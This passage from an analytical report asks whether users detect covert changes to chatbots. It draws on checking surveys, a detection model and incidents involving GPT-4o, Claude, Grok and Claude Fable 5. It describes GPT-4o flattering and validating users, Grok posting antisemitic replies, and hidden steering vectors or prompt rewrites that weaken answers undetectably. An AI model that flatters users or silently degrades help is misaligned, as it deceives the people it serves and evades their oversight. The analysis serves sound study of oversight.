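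Suppose that 100 people receive an altered answer, 20 of them check it, and 30 of the 100 know enough to find the fault if they look. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives an estimate of six people who find it. But if careful people also tend to be knowledgeable, 15 of the 20 checkers might find the fault, and if experts skip the check because they trust their own judgement, only two might. The correct second factor is the share of checkers who can find the fault, which would be 75% in the first case and 10% in the second, even though 30% of all recipients could find it in both.

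The first factor is also conditional, since it is the rate at which people check altered answers. They will check more often than usual if the alteration looks odd, and may check less often if it looks polished.

### How often people say they check

Most people say they sometimes check AI answers, and few say they always do. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans an open question about checking for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes (13% said always), and 24% said they rarely or never did. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users in the same month. Only 14 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

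Other surveys report quite different rates of checking. In The National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4% of AI users say they always verify its output, compared with 14% of daily users. The security company F-Secure (2026) found that 29.9% regularly check chatbot answers and 35.5% rarely or never do, although nearly nine in ten consider checking mostly or fully their own responsibility. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that 84.6% cross-check, while *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study in which 66% of employees trusted AI outputs without checking them.

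Some of the disagreement must come from the wording. When *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked people which kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content and 51.6% chose numbers. The samples differ, but it is hard to believe they differ enough to explain the gap between 68% and Warren and colleagues' 14 people in 1,000.

These surveys also measure how many people say they check AI answers, but the estimate depends on the share of answers they check. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they sometimes check.

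People often check an output because something about it makes them suspicious. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool, so they would be least careful when an alteration followed a long run of good answers. In *Alignment Debt*, people who had experienced reliability problems were more likely to cross-check (91.5%) than people who had not (80.8%).

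Programmers have more reason to check, since faulty code can break a product. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code. Coding agents make reading every line harder because they can write large changes on their own. Of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspected the list of changed lines, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read carefully reported fewer such bugs.

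### What people do when researchers can see them

The best observations come from Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. A chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start, and it was wrong for three of the questions. On each question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one other page.

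That is probably well above the rate in ordinary use. Every question came with a web search button, participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and they knew the browser extension they had installed was tracking them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

Yazan and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer by opening other pages when it was wrong. Checking depended instead on how much they trusted chatbots in general. So for plausible errors, people's average checking rate is a reasonable substitute for their rate on wrong answers. Participants who knew more about AI were better at rejecting wrong answers but no more likely to check, so checking and the ability to reject wrong answers seem to have been roughly unrelated in this group.

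Individuals were consistent in whether they checked. Counting only pages that were not AI tools, 82 people checked on all six questions and 63 on none. If everyone had had the same 55% chance of checking on each question, five or six people would have checked on all six and about two on none.

When a provider alters many answers, the share of users who check at least one of them depends on how checking is spread across users. With an average checking rate of 20%, if everyone checks one answer in five at random, 89% of people would check at least one of ten altered answers. If a fifth of people check everything and the rest check nothing, the figure would stay at 20% however many answers the provider altered.

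Other observations show less checking, but they are harder to interpret. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's source links got the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. That figure is rough because the sample was small, and some students may have relied on their own knowledge instead of checking the links.

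Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced code, a document or another finished piece of work, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They may have been less careful because the work looked finished, but they may also have tested it outside the conversation, where Anthropic could not see.

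In the study of open-source developers, screen recordings of 44 programming tasks show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. That is consistent with the 75% who said they read every line. In a two-hour task it would be about eleven minutes, enough to read a short change but not a long one. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers mostly either kept an AI suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. In *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), reviewers often approved AI-written changes to build files, the scripts that assemble a program, with little more than "Looks Good To Me". Neither paper shows how carefully the developers or reviewers read the code before deciding.

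### Whether the spreadsheet results carry over

People find roughly 60% of the errors when they inspect a spreadsheet, which is the obvious starting point for estimating the second link. There are good reasons to think the rate is lower for AI answers, and some reasons to think it is higher.

An experimental spreadsheet has a right answer and stays the same while people inspect it. Panko points out that this is why researchers can know every error in it, whereas in a working spreadsheet they know only the errors someone has found. A chatbot's answer often has no single correct version, and a weakened answer may contain no error to find. Answers can also vary each time someone asks. Ouyang and Narechania asked each of nine chatbots 30 questions, five times each, in fresh chats. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, but DeepSeek's number varied. A DeepSeek user who took a shorter list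 as a sign of a downgrade would often be wrong.

People also usually check an AI answer with a quick search rather than half an hour with a workbook. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so the result probably understates how much a search helps with easier questions.

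Panko also describes a study by Allwood of people solving statistics problems. Many of the errors they missed had not made them suspicious. They caught many other errors by pausing to check their work for no particular reason. People who check a chatbot's output only when something looks wrong skip these routine checks, which are probably the best defence against a plausible alteration.

However, AI users have options that a spreadsheet inspector lacks. They can ask the same question again, try another company's chatbot, or compare answers with other users. Asking again can expose a careless answer, but it can reveal a change to the system only if the user has kept an old answer for comparison.

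Another provider's chatbot is more useful for detecting a slant, because it is unlikely to favor the same sponsor. But few people compare chatbots. Warren and colleagues found that this was among the least common ways of checking, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, no more than a quarter of participants opened another AI source on any one question. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. Their accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of people who compare tools rather than the effect of comparing them.

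The strongest argument that users would notice a change is that there are so many of them. If each affected user has a 1% chance of reporting a change correctly, and the chances are independent, at least one of 1,000 will almost certainly do so. But in the spreadsheet experiments, some errors were so hard to see that extra inspectors added little, and the teams that did better than individuals were all looking at the same spreadsheet. Chatbot users mostly ask different questions, so they can't compare their answers line by line.

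The spreadsheet figure probably applies best to code, because code stays fixed once the model has written it and people can run it. A rate of 50% seems reasonable for a definite error in code or a factual answer. Judging by the face-search and book experiments, it is far too high for a change in overall quality or emphasis.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a provider alters one answer for each of 1,000 users. The rates here are round numbers chosen for illustration. If 20% of these users check the answer, 200 do so. If half of the checkers find the fault, that leaves 100. If 10% of those conclude that the provider changed something, and all of them say so, there are ten correct reports:

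0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% of affected users

The first two links together give 10%, which is at least consistent with the 7% to 21% of students who became suspicious of the rigged calculator's smaller errors.

The third link has much less evidence behind it. About 15% of participants suspected manipulation in the study that altered eyewitness answers, and nobody did in the Argentine interviews. Chatbot users may be more likely to blame the provider, because they have heard that companies update their models. The calculation also assumes that everyone who reaches the right conclusion reports it, but many participants in the choice blindness experiments did not report swaps they had noticed.

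Now suppose the provider has another 1,000,000 users whose answers it has not altered. If 0.1% of them wrongly report that the system has changed, the provider receives 1,000 false reports, and the ten correct reports make up about 1% of the total.

Affected users were ten times as likely to complain (a d′ of about 0.76), but there are so few of them that most complaints are mistaken. Counting complaints would not reveal the change either. Even if mistaken complaints were independent of each other, their number would typically vary by about 32 from one period to the next, so ten more would not stand out. The provider would have to alter answers for more than 6,000 users before the extra complaints exceeded twice that variation.

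A provider that knew which users it had affected could see the difference by comparing their reports with those from unaffected users. Someone reading a public forum sees only the two kinds of report mixed together. The content of the reports may help, since ten people who all describe the same sponsor are more convincing than 1,000 people with unrelated complaints. But false complaints can also resemble each other after a rumor spreads.

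### How much each input matters

Let N be the number of affected users, M the number of unaffected users, and r the rate of false complaints. The ratio of true to false reports is then

N × P(C) × P(F | C) × P(A | C and F) ÷ (M × r)

Doubling any of the three links doubles the number of true reports. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
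|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Checking: 60% instead of 20% | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Finding: 80% instead of 50% | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Finding: 10% instead of 50% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Attributing: 50% instead of 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Attributing: 1% instead of 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| False complaints: 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| False complaints: 1% instead of 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
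| Affected users: 100,000 instead of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Raising the finding rate to 100% would only double the number of true reports, while perfect checking would multiply that number by five and perfect attribution by ten. Giving people a reliable way to tell a change from an ordinary mistake would therefore help more than training them to inspect answers more skilfully. Even if every affected user checked, found the fault and blamed the provider, half of all reports would still be false.

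The 20% checking rate is based on data that vary widely. It lies between the 12% click rate for ChatGPT's links and the 62% or more of Yazan and colleagues' participants who opened another page. The finding rate comes from many experiments, mostly on spreadsheets, and applying it to chatbots is an assumption. The 10% attribution rate is close to a guess. With rates of 60% for checking, 60% for finding and 15% for attribution, 5.4% of affected users would report the change correctly. With rates of 10%, 10% and 1%, one in 10,000 would.

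The rate of false complaints and the numbers of affected and unaffected users are pure assumptions. The rate can't be found by counting complaints on a forum, because nobody outside the company knows which of those users received an altered answer.

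## Unannounced changes in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

Large numbers of users might together notice a change that hardly any of them would notice alone. Some evidence comes from incidents in 2025 and early 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok) all changed how their products behaved with little or no announcement. Users complained, and the companies later explained what had happened. Nobody arranged these incidents for research, but they still allow a comparison between what changed and what users reported. The comparison relies on the companies' accounts, which outsiders mostly can't check and which don't give the number of affected users who complained.

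In the table, the time to confirmation runs from the start of the change to the company's first public acknowledgement, unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Change | Began | Use affected | First to notice | Time to confirmation | Caught by internal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores some criticism of Musk and Trump | February 2025 | Not published | Users reading its instructions | Soon after users pointed it out | An employee bypassed approval |
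| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | All GPT-4o use in ChatGPT | Some of OpenAI's testers | Within a week | No |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | Not published | Users and a reporter | Under 2 days | Someone bypassed review |
| Grok posts antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025 | Not published | Users and xAI | 2 days | No |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later 16% | Users | 5 weeks | No |
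| Claude picks wrong words (two faults) | 25–26 August 2025 | Not published | Not stated | 5 days to 2 weeks | No |
| ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages | September 2025 | Not published | A user reading technical data | 1 day after discovery | Deliberate change |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Most users | Users | Announced at the start | Yes, as a slight decline |
| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions once idle for over an hour | Users | 4 weeks | No |
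| Claude Code keeps replies short | 16 April 2026 | Not published | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 1 week | No |

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, a scoring system rated the model's answers, and the model became more likely to write answers that scored well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

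OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them specifically tracked flattery. The small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday usage data and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

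The trial users gave no warning, but the problem came to light within three days of the full release. This may be partly because people enjoy being flattered. In Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, people were least likely to object to a slant that matched their own opinion. A trial that averages users' approval will miss a fault that most of them enjoy, while a full release also reaches the few who find it disturbing.

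The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August 2025.

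The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

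The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the software chose each token. The choice is partly random, but to avoid nonsense the software picks only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. To find them, it has to rank tokens by probability, which means combining results from many chips because Claude is too large for one.

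The model calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them run faster. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the selection. Engineers had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

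In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround for it. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With some model settings and some numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

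### Why the reports contradicted each other

Sticky routing alone could make users disagree about whether Claude had got worse. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong server and each user sends 20 messages in one conversation. If requests were misrouted at random, 97% of users would get at least one bad answer and the average user would get about three, so nearly everyone would have the same mild complaint. If routing were perfectly sticky, 16% of users would get 20 bad answers and the other 84% would get none. A minority would then say Claude had become useless and most would say nothing had changed, with each group accurately describing its own conversations.

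The real pattern was probably somewhere between these extremes. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. People who used Claude through other companies were affected much less. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. On Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000.

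The three faults also had different symptoms. One user might complain about a stray Thai word, another about broken code and a third about generally careless answers. Anyone who re-entered a prompt to check a complaint would often have got a good answer, because the request went to another server or the bug did not recur.

Anthropic's staff had the same difficulty. Some users reported worse answers in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback, and some of them may not have been about the fault. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

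Anthropic acknowledged one problem fairly soon. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) relayed the company's notice on 30 August that some requests to Opus 4.1 had got worse answers for 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the second fault. In a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed two more bugs on 9 September and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find them.

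The jump in complaints suggests roughly how large a fault has to be before users' reports stand out. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, reports of it were lost among ordinary complaints, but they stood out as the share rose towards 16%. The routing error may not account for the whole jump, however, because the other two faults had started only a few days earlier.

### The safety router in ChatGPT

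OpenAI deliberately rerouted sensitive conversations, as it had said it would. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, it said it would "soon" send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

On 27 September, a post on X reported that ChatGPT was already switching models, based on technical data that ChatGPT sends to the user's device with each answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced the next day. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing the system, which switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Like the original safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the switching was covert even though it was publicly described.

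Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges between one user and ChatGPT. When the user asked the chatbot to condense its last reply, the model the user had selected answered. When the user first praised the chatbot, called it by a pet name and then made much the same request, a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered. The label is good evidence that the model had changed, but weaker evidence that the affectionate wording caused the switch, because the two requests came at different points in the conversation and earlier messages may also have affected the routing. Lex's broader point, that the router responded to more than acute distress, is consistent with Turley's reference to "sensitive or emotional topics", which The Decoder noted.

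Some users had apparently also felt a difference in the answers themselves, since Turley's statement began by acknowledging strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses. But it was the technical data that revealed the cause. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying customers objected to the switching and had no way to turn it off. A post in an October forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes OpenAI as saying that a "Used GPT-5" note would sometimes appear under a rerouted reply. Users who saw the note no longer had to inspect the data.

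OpenAI's statements do not give the share of messages it rerouted. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the company's figures show that about 0.15% of weekly conversations concern suicide or self-harm. The share rerouted was probably higher, since the router also covered other emotional subjects.

### Grok's changing instructions

In February 2025, users discovered a change to Grok by reading its public system prompt rather than by inferring it from Grok's answers. Someone had added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin told users that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

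In May 2025, Grok's answers alone were enough to reveal a change, because it began to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball players or a picture of a dog. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour that day. The behaviour stopped within hours, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports the company's claim that whoever made the change had got around its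 review process. xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock.

The July changes were harder to tell apart. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users were accusing the chatbot of moving to the right. The same day, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update from the night before, which had brought back old instructions, though a user might reasonably have blamed the instruction about the media.

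According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI removed parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered. It identified the instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, but not the instruction about the media. Users had noticed the behaviour, but they could easily have picked the wrong cause, even though some of the instructions were public.

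The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company said it had seen the bad replies on the morning after the update, and thanked users on X for their feedback. Grok was easier to monitor than most chatbots because it posted these replies in public, where other people could see them and compare them with the replies they had received. A user who gets a strange answer in a private conversation has to decide alone whether it is a mistake, a joke or a change. The May and July changes also produced answers that were absurd or offensive enough for almost anyone to recognise as wrong.

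### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained for about seven weeks in 2026 before Anthropic published a full explanation on 23 April. By then, it had reversed a reduction in the default reasoning level on 7 April, fixed a bug that deleted earlier reasoning on 10 April and removed a limit on reply length on 20 April.

The first change was not hidden. Anthropic had seen slightly lower intelligence in its own tests and accepted this in return for faster answers. After users complained, it added notices and a clearer control to show that they could restore the old setting, but most stayed on the lower one. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may not have noticed a difference or seen the notices.

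The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside the company then made it hard to reproduce. But when the software deleted old reasoning, the stored copy of the conversation no longer matched, so the system had to process the text again. Anthropic thinks this is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected. Like the number of results on the face-search screen, usage was something people could measure without judging the quality of the output.

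The limit on reply length passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests as part of its investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop. If that means three more failures in every 100 tasks, an individual user would be unlikely to notice, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time fails on about 20 tasks in 100, and that number typically varies by about four from one batch to the next.

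Some complaints were much more severe. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that other users said Anthropic's responses had made them feel "gaslit". Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that AMD's AI director filed an analysis of 6,852 sessions on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. The post presents this as AMD finding the fault first, which is uncertain because Anthropic says it began investigating in early March. The analysis was still far more useful than an impression, because a large set of saved sessions can show how the tool used to behave.

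LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says Anthropic silently degraded the tool while users assumed they were at fault. Anthropic had explained the first change inside the product, so "silently" is too strong for that one. The users' self-blame resembles that of participants in the choice blindness experiments.

### Complaints with no confirmed change

Many similar complaints have not led to any confirmed change. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes to its models after release, and many people attributed the complaints to changing expectations, according to The Decoder. In April 2024, after complaints about Claude 3, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the model's files were exactly the same as at launch and that every server ran the same software (Willison, 2024). That August,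 after complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic said that it had changed neither the model nor the software that served it, and that its first investigation had found no widespread problem (Willison, 2024).

A sincere denial shows only that the company does not know of a change. The faults of August 2025 did not alter Claude's weights, so a statement that the weights were the same would have been true but would not have explained the problems users saw. In December 2024, four months after telling users that nothing had changed, Anthropic found the earlier fault, which sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic's account does not give a start date for that fault, so there is no good reason to blame it for the complaints of summer 2024. But the discovery does show that the serving software could contain a fault the company did not know about.

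Reports of "degraded performance" can also be misleading. IsDown's *Degraded performance for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes an incident on 17 August 2026 in which an unusual number of requests to the two models failed over about 1.6 hours. This is not evidence that the successful requests got worse answers, although a frustrated user might remember it that way.

Chance alone will convince some people that an unchanged model has declined. Imagine a model that fails on 10% of tasks, and a million people who each give it 20 tasks a week. The average person will see two failures a week, but about 4%, or 43,000 people, will see at least five in any week. To them, the model will seem to have become more than twice as bad, and most will see an improvement the following week. If even a small fraction of them post about it, there will always be new complaints online.

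People also change what they ask for, and they can mistake a harder task for a worse model, like the participants in the face-search experiment. A programmer who has had good results with short scripts may move on to a large, badly documented program, where the same model fails more often.

Users' expectations also rise, as Chen and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena voters who judged unchanged models. This can explain dissatisfaction that grows slowly over months, but it doesn't explain a sudden jump like the one on 29 August 2025 well. A sudden jump in complaints about one model on one company's servers is more likely to have a technical cause. Timing isn't conclusive, though. A widely shared post can prompt thousands of people to look for faults on the same day, and they will find some because every model makes mistakes.

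Willison remarked in August 2025 that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, which made the confirmed fault in Opus 4.1 notable. The public record fits that description, but an unconfirmed complaint may still be true. After Anthropic found the token-selection bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, it realised that users' reports about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. If the bug had affected only Opus 3, those reports might have remained unexplained and been attributed to users' rising expectations.

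### Changes that nobody noticed

The table includes only changes that somebody noticed. The public record would look the same whether the companies had made ten such changes and people had noticed all of them, or had made 200 and people had noticed ten. The incidents therefore can't show what share of these changes users as a group notice, however quickly they noticed the known ones.

Some changes almost went unrecorded. Anthropic's account mentions the December 2024 fault only as background to the larger fault of 2025. Anthropic also thinks the token-selection bug may have affected Sonnet 4, but it couldn't reproduce the bug there, so it removed the code as a precaution. On Amazon's service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers' reports might never have revealed it without the much larger problem on Anthropic's own servers.

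A possible unrecorded change to Grok is harder to assess. After xAI removed the February 2025 instruction, the chatbot again named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, but only in softened or qualified terms. The Decoder reported that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated the criticism, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The publication suggested that xAI may have influenced the answers in another way, such as by retraining the model. Random variation or different source material could also explain the difference, and xAI did not confirm a change.

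The unrecorded cases probably differ from the recorded ones. People are more likely to notice a change if it affects many users, produces strange answers or happens in public, so smaller and more ordinary changes are more likely to go unrecorded. Most recorded cases were accidents or had effects the company did not intend. A company that deliberately changed its model's answers could try to avoid obvious signs.

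Among the deliberate changes, users identified Grok's February instruction by reading the prompt and ChatGPT's router by reading technical data, both of which the companies had left accessible. If the companies had kept the prompt private and removed the model's name from the data, users would have had only the answers as evidence.

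## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits on AI development work

For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 give weaker help with some AI development work, and nothing in an answer showed users when this happened. But Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page document about testing and risks that it published with the model on 9 June.

### What Anthropic said it would do

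Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including a hidden one. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording about the hidden safeguard, which applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples included building the systems that prepare a new model's training data, spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

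Anthropic handled other sensitive requests openly. When its classifiers detected a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

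### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the model's effectiveness. The simplest is prompt modification, in which software adds to or rewrites a request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user still sees the original message. The hidden instructions in the e-book and basic income experiments worked in much the same way.

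A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. At each stage of processing, a model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two kinds of text, such as expert code and beginners' code, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v. If h is the list of activations at some stage, the software replaces it with

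h + αv

where α sets how hard to push. A small α might make an answer only slightly less expert.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that changes or adds only a small number of weights. In one common version, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights (16 million) stays unchanged, and the training sets the values in two narrow tables, with as few as 64,000 numbers in total, that combine to form a correction to it. A provider could train such a correction on mediocre answers and apply it only to certain requests.

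Anthropic did not publish which of these methods the released safeguard used, or how much worse it made the answers. All three would probably leave users fewer clues than a switch to another model, because a different model often writes in a noticeably different style, while a weakened Fable 5 could give worse answers in its usual style. Anthropic's guarantee that a model's weights never change wouldn't have protected users, because prompt modification and steering vectors don't change the weights.

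### How the policy came to light

Willison credits Jonathon Ready, who wrote a blog post about the policy, with drawing attention to the passage. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the passage was on page 13 of the card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release.

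None of the critics Goldman quotes described receiving a weakened answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, based his objections on reading the card. He wrote on launch day that the benchmark scores were so good that he hardly needed to test the model to know it was an incredible tool.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode* is the closest thing to a first-hand report of noticing the safeguard. It is a post by a heavy user of language models who had tried Fable 5 on a machine learning project that day. The model had felt just like Opus 4.8, and the user had planned to try again the next day in case the fault was their own. An affected user might well have reacted this way, but nothing in the post shows that the safeguard had affected the answers. Most machine learning projects have nothing to do with frontier language models, and new models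 disappoint people for many reasons. The post also links to Ready's article, so the user already knew about the safeguard when describing the impression.

There seems to be no public record of anyone detecting the safeguard from Fable 5's answers. This is weak evidence that users couldn't detect it, because they had very little opportunity. The model was new, so nobody had earlier Fable 5 answers to compare with. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus later said the limits were secret for two days. On 12 June Anthropic suspended all access after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. By the time Anthropic restored access, the policy had changed.

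The safeguard also rarely took effect. Suppose that 100,000 organisations tried Fable 5 in those two days, with one user each. Fewer than 100 users would have received weakened answers. If 1% of them correctly reported a change, as in the earlier illustrative calculation, that would have produced at most one correct report. If 0.1% of the other users wrongly reported a change, that would have produced about 100 mistaken reports. A tester sending ordinary requests at random would have needed to send more than 3,000, on average, before one was affected.

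Affected organisations may have had a better chance of noticing than this suggests, because each could have received many weakened answers. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests, since 0.03% is 30% of 0.1%. But AI developers probably send much more than the average customer, and if they sent ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

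Finding the passage in the card was much easier, because everyone had the same 319 pages and only one person had to find it and post it.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic's reasons for limiting the model were different from its reasons for hiding the limits. In the card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It is particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but relying on that rule alone would have most helped the developers most willing to break it. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was thinking of rivals, especially in China.

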